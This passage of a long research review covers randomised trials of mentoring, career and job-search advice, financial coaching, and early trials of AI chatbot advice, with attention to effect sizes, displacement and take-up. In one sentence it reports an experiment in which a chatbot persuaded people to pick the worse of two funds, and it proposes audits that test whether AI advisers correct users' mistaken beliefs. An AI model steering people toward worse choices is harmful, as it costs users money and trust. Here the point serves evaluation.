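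In an earlier trial, the research organisation MDRC randomly assigned individual support among 1,501 students in 24 schools and found mostly no effect on schoolwork. Goldman and Gracie point out that the comparison students attended the same schools, so they also benefited from anything the coordinator did for everyone, such as attendance campaigns. The trial also lasted only two years, and the benefits in the Texas data built up gradually.

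Both explanations are plausible, but the schools that adopted the programme may also have been improving for other reasons. Two findings count against this: the schools had followed the same trends as their matches before the coordinator arrived, and low-risk students in the same schools did not gain. However, only about 27% of the high-risk students received individual support. If that support produced the whole effect, the gain per supported student would be 0.18 divided by 0.27, or 0.67 SD, which is very large for regular meetings and referrals. More students may have had support at some point in the three years, the coordinator's work with the whole school may have contributed, or the 0.18 estimate may be too high. Goldman and Gracie do not make this calculation, because it is valid only if the programme works entirely through individual support.

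### Coaching students by text message

Oreopoulos and Petronijevic (2018) observe that economists have studied what colleges spend far more than what students themselves put into their education. Coaches try to change what students put in by helping them with goals, study habits and deadlines. Coaches' time is expensive, so several teams have tested whether text messages can provide the same help at almost no cost.

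In *Improving Non-Academic Student Outcomes Using Online and Text-Message Coaching*, Oreopoulos, Petronijevic and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of coaching with more than 3,000 undergraduates at a Canadian university. Students offered coaching reported better experiences in a follow-up survey, but their grades and the number of credits they earned did not change. A better experience at university has value in itself, but it doesn't replace passing courses if that was the aim.

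Whether students know the sender may matter. *Digital Messaging to Improve College Enrollment and Success* describes two trials run side by side from 2015 to 2016. In a national version, counsellors from an outside organisation texted high-school students about once a month, with mostly no effect. In a Texas version, students heard from their own school counsellors every week or two. These students completed more of the steps towards college, and enrolment rose in some groups. But they also received at least twice as many messages and went to different schools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of knowing the counsellor.

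Behavioral Scientist's *Why Aren't Text Message Interventions Designed to Boost College Success Working* suggests another reason large campaigns disappoint. People now get so many automated texts that they pay less attention to each one, and the information in them is less likely to be new. A message that helped students ten years ago could therefore have no effect on students today.

Offering people a human coach does not always improve their outcomes. *Experimental Estimates of College Coaching on Postsecondary Reenrollment* (Turner and Gurantz, 2025) reports a trial that offered remote one-on-one coaching to half of about 8,000 people who had left college without a degree. The offer did not increase re-enrollment, and the trial was large enough to rule out a gain of more than 2 percentage points. That limit applies to being offered coaching, not to receiving it. If only one person in five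 had accepted, the data would still allow a gain of up to 10 points among those coached.

### Methods worth copying

Both Big Brothers Big Sisters trials assigned places by lottery. There were never enough volunteer mentors for everyone, so this was at least as fair as the usual queue. In 1991 only 32 families refused to take part, partly because anyone who refused would have to wait 12 months anyway. Both trials analyzed all participants in the group they were assigned to, including those who never got a mentor. An AI service rarely runs out of places, so its evaluators will need a different reason to make some people wait.

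The most valuable idea to copy is the link to tax records, which found 92% of participants two decades later, at the same rate in both groups, without relying on their memory or their willingness to answer questions. In the later trial, nine in ten families agreed to release juvenile justice files, but the agencies took so long to supply them that many participants turned 18 first and had to give permission again. The team lost access to about 88 people's records as a result. Asking at the start for permission that lasts past 18, where the law allows it, would avoid this problem. Paying both groups the same for their answers might also have narrowed the gap in response rates.

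### Why some programmes worked and others did not

The programmes with the best results lasted a year or more and gave each young person one adult who knew them. Communities In Schools also provided practical help. The text campaigns that failed had little of this. Goldman and Gracie cite experiments in which personal support made college-access programmes, rent assistance, housing vouchers and job training more effective. This suggests that guidance helps more when people also get the means to act on it.

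The pattern is only a hypothesis, because no one randomised these features across the programmes. The Cambridge-Somerville programme had all of them, yet the boys did no better. Comparing long matches with short ones within a trial would not help either, because a mentor is more likely to stay with a teenager who turns up and gets on well with adults, and that teenager would probably have done better anyway.

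To learn which part of a program matters, an evaluator has to assign the parts separately. *Staying Connected* (Ortega, Pellerito and Turner, 2026) uses an experiment to study text messages from coaches at an adult high school. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Behavioral Interventions at the Goodwill Excel Center*, a design Patrick Turner registered in 2020 for an adult high school in Austin, Texas, shows how to separate the effect of a coach from that of texts. It randomly assigns 1,000 students to three groups. One gets a career and college coach and text reminders, one gets only the reminders, and one gets the school's usual services. The difference in outcomes between the first two groups is the effect of adding the coach.

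A trial needs many participants to measure the effect of each part of a program separately. Only 28% of students at the school finished their diploma. With about 333 students in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the coach's effect if the coach raised that rate to roughly 38%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise of 5 percentage points, it would need about 1,300 students in each group.

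## What trials of career guidance and job-search advice found

Trials of job-search advice come closer to testing advice on its own than mentoring trials do. An employment agency can send suggestions to only some of its clients and later check its records to see who found work.

Psychologists who study career advice mostly look at career counselling, which helps people choose an occupation, and ask participants afterwards how confident and decided they feel. Economists study help for unemployed people and measure whether those people get jobs and how much they earn.

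### Confidence is easier to change than employment

*Effectiveness of career choice interventions* (Whiston, Li and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis of career counselling studies. Effects in this field tend to be larger than those in employment trials, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the advice. A counsellor works directly on a client's confidence, whereas getting a job also depends on employers, vacancies and other applicants. Researchers often measure confidence soon after the last session, before the effect could fade. Gratitude can also lead clients to report more confidence.

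An effect of the same size in standard deviations (SD) is also much harder to achieve for employment than for confidence. On a seven-point confidence questionnaire where one SD is 1.2 points, a course has an effect of 0.3 SD if participants answer about a third of a point higher on average. But if half of the comparison group finds work, one SD of employment is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.3 SD would mean 15 more people in every hundred getting a job. All the employment effects reported below are much smaller than that.

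More confidence is not always a benefit. In a French trial described below, 69% of the comparison group took longer to find work than they had expected. Accurate advice might have made these people less confident, and a researcher who used confidence as a measure of success would have counted that as harm.

Card, Kluve and Weber's *What Works?* reviewed more than 200 evaluations of programmes for unemployed people, such as training and job-search help. On average, the programmes had almost no effect on employment in the short run, but the effects became more positive two to three years after they ended. The gains were larger for programmes that built skills, for women and for people who had been out of work for a long time.

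Reviews of this kind do not always separate advice from pressure. Belot, Kircher and Muller point out in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (2019) that an earlier 2010 review by the same three economists put job-search help in the same category as sanctions for people who fail to search. Someone who finds work after meeting a caseworker may have received a useful tip or may have feared losing their benefits.

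### Suggesting other occupations

Belot and colleagues tested advice with no threat attached. People who lose a job often look only for the same kind of work, even when few employers are offering it. The team invited 300 job seekers in Edinburgh to a computer room once a week for 12 weeks to search real vacancies. For the first three weeks, everyone used a standard search page. Half could then try a page that suggested occupations that people often moved into from the job seeker's chosen one, or that needed similar skills.

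The suggestions increased job interviews by 44%. The gain came mainly from people who had been searching narrowly, whose interviews roughly doubled. People who had been searching widely became more selective and showed no clear increase in interviews.

The trial found no sign that the extra interviews led to more jobs, but with 300 participants, few of whom found work during the study, it was too small to settle the question. Employers might also be more willing to interview someone from another occupation than to hire them.

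A second trial, *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2022), measured employment directly. The researchers added similar suggestions to the job-search site of a company that the British government pays to help people into work. The 800 participants had been unemployed for more than five years on average, and over half had a disability. The two main outcomes, registered before the trial, were finding a job that lasted at least six months and earning more than a set total.

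The suggestions improved both outcomes by 3 to 5 percentage points, or 20% to 40% in relative terms. Both results were significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. Belot, Kircher and Muller's 2026 journal version still describes the effects as positive and large.

The main analysis leaves out about 600 other eligible people who never searched on the site. This does not create the bias that would come from dropping non-users from the advised group alone, because the researchers dropped them from both groups and nobody could tell which group they were in until they used the site. If the suggestions had no effect on people who never saw them, adding the 600 back should shrink the estimates by about two-fifths. Belot and colleagues report that the estimates fell only slightly, to just below statistical significance. If so, among the 600, those assigned to the suggestions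 did better than the rest despite never seeing any, and part of the apparent benefit was probably luck.

The online suggestions were far cheaper than human advice, because showing them to one more person costs almost nothing. For comparison, Belot and colleagues cite an in-person programme for long-term unemployed people in Geneva, which cost 1,000 Swiss francs a month for each extra participant for six months and 500 a month after that, or 9,000 francs for a full year. It raised employment by about 5 percentage points in its first year and had no effect in its second.

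The strongest evidence for suggesting occupations to job seekers is in *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* (Belot, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial run with the Dutch employment agency. The trial covered 30,129 people looking for work in 21 occupations with few vacancies per job seeker. The agency sent 20,125 of them, chosen at random, a message that explained how poor their prospects were and suggested occupations with better ones. The suggestions came from job changes recorded in millions of CVs. Almost 80% of recipients opened the message.

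The main analysis covers about 10,000 people who had no paid work and whose occupations had poor prospects for lasting reasons, not just because of the pandemic. After 18 months, employment was 5.2% higher, hours worked 6.0% higher and earnings 6.4% higher among those who were sent the message than in the comparison group. These are relative changes, so if half of the comparison group had jobs, a 5.2% increase would be 2.6 percentage points.

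The message probably worked because it contained information people didn't have. In a survey before the trial, most job seekers said they were considering other occupations, but their estimates of their chances of finding work in those occupations were hardly related to the real chances.

### A brochure that cost less than a euro

More general advice had a less certain effect in Germany. In *Learning about Job Search* (2015), Altmann, Falk and colleagues ran a trial with about 54,000 newly unemployed people. Some received a brochure that said the economy was recovering, that searching hard helps and that they should look for jobs in several ways. It also described how unemployment can affect health and relationships.

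Over the next year, people who were sent the brochure worked 1.2 to 1.4 days more than the others and earned €144 to €155 more, but most of these estimates were not statistically significant. The effects were clearer among people at high risk of long-term unemployment, who worked 4.7 days more and earned about €450 more, increases of roughly 4%.

The researchers used characteristics recorded before the trial to predict who was at risk. Using the same people to build the prediction and to estimate the effect can bias the result, because the prediction then partly reflects those people's luck. When the researchers used different people for the two steps, the results were almost identical.

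The brochure cost less than €1 per person to print and post, so a €2 rise in average earnings would have covered it. Yet a trial of 54,000 people could not reliably distinguish a gain of about €150 from no gain. AI advice is also cheap, so it too could be worth providing even if its effect is too small for any affordable trial to detect. But its low cost does not show that it helps, and bad advice could easily cost a job seeker more than €2.

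### Bob Emploi

The closest forerunner of an AI careers adviser was Bob Emploi, a free website that the non-profit Bayes Impact launched in France in 2016 and built with data from Pôle emploi, the French public employment agency. Bayes Impact's chief executive said the site could reduce unemployment by up to 10%.

Users entered details such as their age, education, location and target occupation, and how many applications they had sent and interviews they had attended. The site scored their chances of finding work and ranked the steps they should take. For example, it might tell someone with many applications but few interviews to improve their CV. It also helped users plan their search and sent reminders and encouragement, but it did not list vacancies.

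The site tailored its advice to each user, with recommendations based on the developers' interviews with recruiters, caseworkers and career coaches. Bayes Impact had hoped to use machine learning to find out what helps people get work, but the predictions were not accurate enough because Pôle emploi's records didn't show what jobs people had found or how they had searched.

*Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* (Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the website Bob Emploi with 212,277 people who had been unemployed for a year or less. Anyone in France could use the site, so the researchers randomised who was encouraged to use it. They invited 56.3% of the participants to a 90-minute session about the site at their local agency and sent them three emails about it. Of those invited, 27.2% attended a session or opened an account, compared with 0.2% of the others. The table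 shows the effects of the invitation, with intervals based on the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Not invited | Effect of the invitation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used personal contacts to look for work | 62.3% | +1.7 points | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| Hours of job search per week | 7.6 | −0.08 | −0.22 to 0.05 |
| Felt supported in the search (0–10) | 3.83 | +0.05 | about 0 to 0.11 |
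| Felt motivated in the search (0–10) | 6.96 | −0.05 | −0.09 to about 0 |
| Well-being (0–10) | 5.17 | +0.03 | −0.02 to 0.07 |
| Had any job within 18 months | 59.1% | +0.02 points | −0.40 to 0.44 |
| Days unemployed over 18 months | 419 | −0.4 | −2.0 to 1.3 |

The first five rows come from an online survey that 22% of participants answered, and the last two from official records. People who were invited followed some of the site's tips, but they didn't search for longer or look at a wider range of jobs. Their expectations didn't become more realistic either, even though the site gave each user an assessment of their chances.

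The invitation had almost no effect on employment, but the effect of using the site is less certain. Dividing the range for the invitation's effect by the 27-percentage-point difference in take-up gives a range of about −1.5 to 1.6 points for people who took part. Some of them attended a session but never used the site, and only 13.2% of those invited opened an account. If the sessions had no effect of their own, the range for people who opened an account is roughly −3.0 to 3.4 points, so a modest benefit to users is possible. But about 41% of participants still had not found a job after 18 months, and reducing that share by a tenth would have required a gain of about 4 points, which is outside even this range.

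An average effect of zero could also combine gains for some people with losses for others. Ben Dhia and colleagues compared the effects by age and education, then used machine learning to search for other groups that might have benefited, but found none.

*Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?* (2026), a later version of the paper, suggests that coaching may need to come with specific job recommendations. The Edinburgh trial fits this idea because its suggestions led straight to vacancies, but the Dutch message raised employment without including any vacancies. Specific recommendations also don't guarantee a large effect. Belot and colleagues describe a trial by Le Barbanchon and colleagues in which an AI system's vacancy recommendations on a public job platform raised employment by only 0.6% after six months.

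Another possible explanation is that the Dutch trial selected people who needed advice and gave them specific information they did not have. Bob Emploi's trial covered all kinds of occupations, and many users had probably already heard the tool's most common tips, such as asking their contacts about jobs. Nobody has randomly assigned these features within a single trial, so the reason for the different results remains uncertain. A modern chatbot could also do more than Bob Emploi, such as rewriting a CV or rehearsing an interview, but its users would still compete for the same vacancies.

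### When one person's job is another's loss

Suppose Ana and Ben apply for the same job, and Ben would normally get it. An adviser helps Ana improve her application, and she gets the job instead. If Ana is in a trial's advised group and Ben is in its comparison group, the advised group will have one more person in work, even though the total number of people in work has not changed. Economists call this displacement. It is a kind of spillover, an effect of the advice on people who did not receive it.

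Displacement can make a well-run randomised trial misleading. For example, a town might have 200 job seekers and 100 vacancies, all of which someone will fill. Without advice, half of the job seekers find work. If an adviser helps 100 of them, chosen at random, and 60 of those find jobs, only 40 jobs are left for the other 100. The trial would measure a gain of 20 percentage points. But compared with having no adviser, the advised group's employment rate rises by only 10 points, the other group's falls by 10, and the total number of people who find work stays the same. If the adviser helped all 200, half would still find work.

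A two-stage design can reveal this displacement. Researchers first randomly decide what share of job seekers in each area will be offered advice, including none in some areas. They then randomly choose who in each area gets the offer. In the example, 50% of job seekers in a similar town with no adviser would be in work. The unadvised people's 40% would therefore show a 10-point loss from displacement, and the advised people's 60% would show a true gain of 10 points.

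In a study published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues used this design to evaluate a French job-placement programme and found that it reduced employment among job seekers who were not offered it. According to Altmann and colleagues, the harm was greatest where unemployment was high, as one would expect if more people were competing for each job.

Steffen Altmann, who led the German brochure trial, later tested online advice across Denmark with another team. *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, the team's short article for IZA World of Labor, describes the trial. The Danish employment agency's website showed some job seekers information about vacancies, suggestions of other occupations, or both. The researchers also varied the share of job seekers who received advice in each local area.

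Advice raised recipients' earnings and working hours by more than 5% in areas where fewer than half of job seekers received it. Belot and colleagues, citing the full paper, put the gain at about 4% to 4.5%. In areas where more than three-quarters received advice, recipients did no better than the comparison group and significantly worse than recipients in areas where fewer people were advised.

Belot and colleagues report that the Danish advice, unlike the advice in the imaginary town, did not appear to harm people who did not receive it. The advised job seekers seem to have followed the same suggestions and competed with one another, which left less competition for the jobs that everyone else wanted.

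Sending people to occupations that are short of workers should cause less crowding. For the Dutch trial, Belot and colleagues used a model of the labour market to estimate that for every three extra jobs the advised people got, other job seekers lost one. The net gain would be two-thirds of the gain among the advised. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, because the researchers did not vary the share of people advised in each area.

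Displacement does not explain why Bob Emploi failed to raise employment. If its users had taken jobs from people who were not invited to use it, employment would have looked higher in the invited group than in the comparison group.

Displacement matters most when advice helps people get things they compete for, such as jobs, flats and university places, and is not a concern for something like advice about sleep. A small trial of an AI careers adviser might find a real gain that disappears once most job seekers in a city use it, especially if it recommends the same few occupations to all of them. To find out, evaluators would have to vary the share of people offered the adviser across areas, as the Danish team did.

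## What trials of financial coaching and business advice found

Displacement is a smaller problem for advice about money than for advice about jobs, because one person can pay off an overdue bill without making anyone else miss a payment. Financial advice is also easier to check. Lenders report debts and missed payments to credit bureaus, which keep records on most borrowers. With a person's permission, an evaluator can use these records to see what happened to their debts instead of relying on their own account.

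Financial coaching resembles the personal advice people seek from chatbots. A coach meets clients one to one, helps them choose goals such as building savings or clearing a debt, and reviews their progress at later meetings.

### Coaching in Miami and New York

*An Evaluation of the Impacts and Implementation Approaches of Financial Coaching Programs* (Theodos, Simms and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of two programmes for people on low and moderate incomes, one in Miami and one in New York. The researchers randomly chose 479 of 945 applicants to get access to a coach and asked the other 466 to wait until the study ended. Theodos, Stacy and Daniels later reported the trial in a journal article, *Client led coaching* (2018).

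Every applicant had expressed interest in coaching, yet only 37% of those offered it in Miami and 56% in New York attended a session. Those who attended typically went twice. The researchers surveyed both groups between about five months and two years after they joined.

In New York, people offered coaching reported an average of $2,190 in their accounts, compared with $1,316 for those not offered it. After adjustment, the difference was $1,187, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to $2,400. In Miami, 48% of those offered coaching had set aside emergency savings, compared with 31% of the others, and the offer raised average emergency savings by $741. Total account balances in Miami rose by $792, but balances vary so much between people that this increase could be due to chance.

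The results for debt are less convincing. According to credit records, the offer of coaching cut total debt in Miami by $10,644 on average. Dividing that by the take-up rate gives a reduction of about $28,500 for each person coached. But when the researchers used a regression to estimate the effect of receiving coaching, they found a reduction of $12,416, with an interval from a fall of about $50,500 to a rise of about $25,700. The two methods gave fairly similar results for most other outcomes, so the Miami debt result probably depends on details of the calculation. In New York, the offer had no clear effect on total debt, but it cut the amount that lenders had passed to debt collectors by $662.

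The summary of the 2015 report lists 19 main measures for each city. At the lenient 10% significance level, nine differed between the groups in Miami and seven in New York. Chance alone would produce about two such differences in each city, so coaching probably had some effect. But only two measures improved in both cities: how often people put money into savings and how many overdue accounts they brought up to date.

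Clients set their own goals, which makes effects harder to detect. If half of a coach's clients are trying to save and half are trying to clear debts, the average effect on savings will be about half the effect on those trying to save.

### What people said they owed

In the Miami survey, participants put their total debts at $6,000 to $7,000 on average, while their credit records showed $56,000 to $61,000. Theodos and colleagues attribute the gap to under-reporting. Some of it may come from mortgages, which were more common in Miami and which people may not have counted. But in New York, where fewer people had mortgages, the survey totals were still only 55% to 60% of those in the credit records. Only 22% to 30% of participants had an accurate idea of their credit score.

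If both groups under-report their debts equally, the comparison between them can still be fair, but coaching could change how much clients report. Coaches tried to go through each client's credit report at the first session, so some clients probably discovered debts they had forgotten. If those clients then reported more of their debts in the survey, coaching would seem to have increased what they owed.

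### A longer programme in Dallas

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of financial coaching*, Skimmyhorn and Turner (2025) tested a year-long programme at Catholic Charities Dallas, a large social-service provider. They randomly offered places to half of 634 applicants and published their analysis plan before they received any outcome data. About two-thirds of those offered a place worked with a coach, and people who enrolled averaged about five months of coaching.

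A year after applying, people who had used a coach because of the offer were 16 percentage points more likely to keep a budget. They also had $441 less debt with collection agencies, but that difference could be due to chance. The table compares the effects on credit scores in the three cities. Scores run from 300 to 850, and the average participant in each city started around 590. The intervals come from the published standard errors and, for Dallas, the published upper limit.

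| Programme | People in the trial | Take-up | Effect of using a coach on credit score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | 514 | 37% | +7 points | −24 to 38 |
| New York | 431 | 56% | +33 points | 9 to 57 |
| Dallas | 634 | about 67% | +6 points | −10 to 22 |

Giving more weight to the more precise estimates produces an average gain of about 13 points, with an interval from roughly 1 to 25. This assumes that coaching had the same true effect in every city, which is possible, since the differences between cities could be due to chance. However, most of the gain comes from New York. Without it, the average is about 6 points, and the true effect could easily be zero.

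### Advice for first-time homebuyers

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) paid for a much larger trial of a shorter service. *Long-Term Impact Report The HUD First-Time Homebuyer Education and Counseling Demonstration* (Peck, Moulton and colleagues, 2021) reports on 5,854 people who had asked one of three national lenders about a mortgage. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group free homebuyer education (six to eight hours) and individual counselling (about an hour). Of that group, 55% used at least some of the services and 25% completed them.

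The team's two main measures of success, chosen before the analysis, were credit scores and whether people ever fell 60 days behind on a mortgage. Four to six years after joining, the group offered help had an average credit score of 721, versus 719 in the comparison group, and about 5% of each group had fallen that far behind. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Much of the advice probably came too late, because 13% of participants had already bought a home when they joined and another 39% had made an offer or signed a purchase agreement. The advice also did not lead people to shop around more for a mortgage, as both groups got quotes from an average of 1.8 lenders.

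The services also had little harm to prevent, because the economy was strong and few people missed payments. At the usual 5% significance level, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious late payments from 5% to about 3.5%. With 55% take-up, the services would have had to cut serious late payments among users by more than half to produce that fall, so a smaller benefit could easily have gone undetected.

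Peck and colleagues found that the offer raised credit scores by 6.4 points among women and by 7.0 points among people under 30. But they examined 17 sets of subgroups, so one or both results could be luck. HUD would need another trial to confirm them before using them to decide whom to advise.

Some early benefits did not last. Moulton (2020) lists improvements in homebuying preparation, financial knowledge and behaviour at the first follow-up, 12 to 18 months after people joined. People offered help were also more satisfied with the homebuying process at that point, but not at the later follow-up. At first, 21% of those offered help and 17% of the comparison group said they would contact a counselling agency or similar organisation before missing a mortgage payment. The comparison group later partly caught up, with the figures at 26% and 24%, a difference that could be due to chance.

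The trial also shows why a single financial outcome can mislead. The offer increased average student debt by $1,496, which would look like harm if it were the only outcome measured. It also raised savings and investments by $4,739 and cut credit-card debt by $492, although the evidence for the fall in card debt was weaker.

### The dispute over financial education

Financial education teaches people about subjects such as interest and budgeting, without necessarily advising them on their own decisions. *Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2014) combined 201 studies and found that efforts to improve financial literacy explained only 0.1% of the variance in financial behaviour. *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors* (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, 2022) combined 76 randomised trials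 covering over 160,000 participants and found that financial education improved both knowledge and behaviour, by about as much as teaching does in other subjects.

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. Variance is the square of the SD, so a modest effect looks tiny when expressed as the share of variance that a programme explains. With two groups of equal size, an effect of *d* SDs explains about *d*²/4 of the variance, so an effect that explains 0.1% is about 0.06 SD. If half of the comparison group saves regularly, an effect of that size means about three more regular savers per hundred people, which could justify a cheap course.

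Even a large effect explains little variance. In Dallas, coaching raised the share of people who kept a budget from about 44% to 60%. In a trial where everyone offered a coach used one, that increase would explain only about 2.5% of the variance in who keeps a budget.

The reviews also used different studies. The earlier review included 13 randomised trials, 75 quasi-experiments and 111 observational studies, according to Kaiser (2019). The observational studies compared people with different levels of existing financial knowledge, so the 0.1% figure for programmes came mostly from quasi-experiments. At most 13 of the 76 trials in the later review could have been in the earlier one. GFLEC's *The Meta-Analysis of Financial Education Programs* reports that the later trials covered 33 countries.

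The 2020 version of the later review (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues) reported effects at least three times as large as the average in the earlier review. The abstract of the published version leaves out that comparison. The randomised trials are the better guide to a course's average effect, but the newer courses may also have been better than the older ones.

When the effects were measured could also explain some of the gap. Fernandes and colleagues found that even long courses had a negligible effect on behaviour after 20 months. A review that included more short follow-ups would therefore find larger effects, even if the courses were equally good.

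### Unused and conflicted advice

Free advice often goes unused, sometimes by the people who need it most. In Miami and New York, applicants with higher credit scores were more likely to see a coach. In the HUD trial, people with more education were more likely to use the services.

Making advice easier to get increases its use. In the HUD trial, 64% of people offered online classes and telephone counselling used at least some of the help, compared with 28% of those offered the same services in person. But outcomes did not clearly differ between the two groups. A chatbot is even easier to reach, so evaluators should expect high take-up but not assume that users will benefit.

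People can also accept advice and then ignore it. Bhattacharya and colleagues studied a large German brokerage that offered customers free, unbiased investment advice. Few accepted, and those who did hardly followed the advice, so the offer did little to improve their investments. Skimmyhorn and Turner cite other research suggesting that people distrust financial advisers, choose ones who confirm their existing views, or reject advice because they are overconfident.

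Clients are sometimes right to ignore an adviser. In an audit study, Mullainathan and colleagues sent trained people to pose as clients of financial advisers, with different investments and beliefs. The advisers often failed to correct mistaken beliefs that suited the advisers' interests, and they steered clients towards funds with higher fees. An adviser might recommend an expensive fund to earn the commission or because they sincerely believe it is better, and removing the commission would solve only the first problem.

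An audit can reveal bad advice that real clients would rate highly, but it cannot show whether clients end up poorer, because the people posing as clients do not invest. Evaluators can test an AI adviser in the same way, by giving it the same financial details with different mistaken beliefs and checking whether it corrects those beliefs. Such tests matter because a chatbot can persuade people to choose the worse of two funds, as the experiment by Greubel and colleagues showed.

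### Mentors and consultants for businesses

Brooks, Donovan and Johnson tested advice for young women who ran very small businesses in Nairobi, Kenya. They randomly assigned each woman to a mentor, to classroom training or to neither. The mentors were successful business owners from the same community. Mentoring raised profits, but the gain faded as the pairs stopped meeting. The classes did not raise profits. A local mentor may know which supplier is cheapest that month, which is hard to teach in a general course.

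When an effect fades, the result depends on when researchers measure it. Suppose a mentor raises a firm's profits by $20 a month for six months, or $120 in total, and then has no effect. A researcher who surveyed the firm only in month three and assumed the gain would last two years would estimate $480, while one who surveyed it only in month 12 would find no effect. The effect of an AI mentor that another team tested with Kenyan entrepreneurs could also fade, although software can remain available after a human mentor leaves.

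Consulting for larger firms in Mexico had longer-lasting effects. Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar randomly offered small and medium-sized firms a year of subsidised consulting. Social security records showed that the firms offered consulting still had more employees years after the programme ended.

Some of that growth might not be new employment. A consultant could persuade a firm to register staff it already employed informally, and the records would show this as hiring. Advised firms might also have grown by taking customers from their competitors. The two trials don't show why one effect lasted longer than the other, because the firms, the advisers and the amount of help all differed.

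### Records, take-up and repeated follow-up

Credit records are worth using wherever people agree to share them. In Dallas, 59% of the people offered coaching and 52% of the comparison group answered the follow-up survey. Full two-year credit records were available for about 70% of the people who had joined early enough, and gratitude to a coach could not affect those records. But credit bureaus have little data on people who rarely borrow from banks. Hispanic people made up 40% of the participants with complete records and 74% of those without, so the results for debt describe only some of the programme's clients. Bureaus also miss cash savings and loans from relatives, which surveys can cover.

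The coaching and homebuyer trials all reported how many people used the help they were offered. Peck and colleagues also reported how many completed it. An AI company could report how many people it invited, how many asked a question and how many came back. These figures would show whether low use might explain a small average effect, and whether the results left out people who never used the service.

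Records from before a trial can show that a result is misleading. A year after random assignment in Dallas, people offered coaching earned over $5,300 a quarter, compared with about $3,300 in the comparison group. But the gap had begun to open two quarters before assignment, so coaching could not have caused all of it. After adjusting for earlier earnings, Skimmyhorn and Turner estimated an average gain of $856 a quarter over the first year. The estimate was statistically significant but came from only 207 people, so it needs confirmation.

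Repeated follow-up also makes noisy outcomes easier to study. Suppose monthly profits average $100 per firm, with a standard deviation of $100. A trial that surveyed each firm once would need nearly 1,600 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% gain. If researchers surveyed each firm in four different months and averaged the answers, they would need just under 1,000 per group, assuming a steady gain and a correlation of 0.5 between profits in any two months. They could also check whether the gain was fading.

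## What trials of AI advice have found so far

Researchers have run fewer trials of AI advice than of human advisers, and most of the AI trials measure how people say they feel rather than their pay, debts or exam results. Two of the largest had conflicting results. In a British trial, people who talked to a chatbot about a personal problem got no more lasting benefit than people who talked to it about their hobbies. In a Mexican trial, access to an AI mental health app improved women's mental health by about 0.3 standard deviations over six months, similar to the effect of some courses of psychotherapy.

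### One conversation in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the British trial. In November 2025, Luettgau and colleagues reported results for 2,302 adults who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Yamashita (2026) reports on the Japanese news site ITmedia that the August 2026 version of the paper covers 6,474 people and adds two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro.

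Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it and then talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes. The researchers surveyed their well-being before the conversation, immediately after and two to three weeks later. In the 2025 sample, about 95% of people completed the last survey, and there was no sign that dropout differed between groups.

The trial randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups. Eight of the groups discussed their chosen problem with a chatbot, and each of the eight had a different combination of three features in the chatbot's instructions: whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete and actionable advice, and whether they included personal details about the participant. The advantage of this factorial design is that everyone in the eight groups helps to test all three features. In the 2025 sample, about 1,000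 people had a chatbot that was given their details and about 1,000 had one that was not, and the same 2,000 people also tested the other two features.

The ninth group talked about a hobby or interest. This active control separates the effect of discussing a problem from the effect of chatting with friendly software for 20 minutes. But the chatbot also gave advice in the hobby conversations, making about 0.4 suggestions per exchange.

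In the August 2026 version, 74.6% to 79.3% of the people who discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 55.4% of those who discussed a hobby. People followed advice on health most often and on careers least often. The Japanese website Pahoo (2026) reports that even among people with very severe problems, an average of 64% followed the advice.

Participants' well-being showed no lasting improvement. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later, that difference had gone and both groups were back at about their original level. The pattern was the same for all three models, so the weaknesses of one chatbot don't explain it.

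In the 2025 version, the last survey combined ten questionnaires into one score. People who had discussed a problem scored 0.02 lower than people who had chatted about hobbies, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Scores of this kind usually have an SD close to 1. If this one did, the interval rules out an advantage over the hobby chat of more than about 0.04 SD. Even the small effect in the first section's invented example, 0.07 SD, would fall outside it.

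Only about 250 people in that sample discussed hobbies, which would normally give a much wider interval. The interval was narrow because the trial compared changes in each person's score, and most people's well-being changes little in three weeks. The short period also limits what the result can show, since three weeks is rarely long enough to find a new job or repair a marriage.

Nor can the interval show whether either conversation was better than none, because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot.

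### Why followers felt better in both groups

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who said they had not. Among people in the 2025 sample who had discussed a problem, the difference at the last survey was 0.11 on the combined score. Taken alone, this difference looks like evidence that the advice worked.

In the hobby group, people who followed the chatbot's suggestions also improved more than those who did not, by 0.17. A photography tip is unlikely to improve someone's life more than good advice about their health or marriage, so the difference is probably due to the kind of people who follow suggestions. They may be more motivated to make changes, or more inclined to tell researchers that they did as the chatbot suggested and feel better for it.

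The timing supports the same conclusion. People who later reported following the advice had already improved more than the others by the end of the 20-minute conversation, before they could have acted on it. Following the advice therefore cannot have caused that part of the difference.

The trial does not show that following advice is useless, though. In the 2025 sample, 75.6% of the people who discussed a problem followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, a gap of 16 percentage points. Suppose that following a chatbot's suggestion, on any subject, raised well-being by 0.11. The extra followers would then raise the average of the groups that discussed a problem by 0.16 × 0.11, or about 0.02, which is well within the interval. To find out whether following advice helps, researchers would need to change the share of people who follow it by much more than 16 percentage points.

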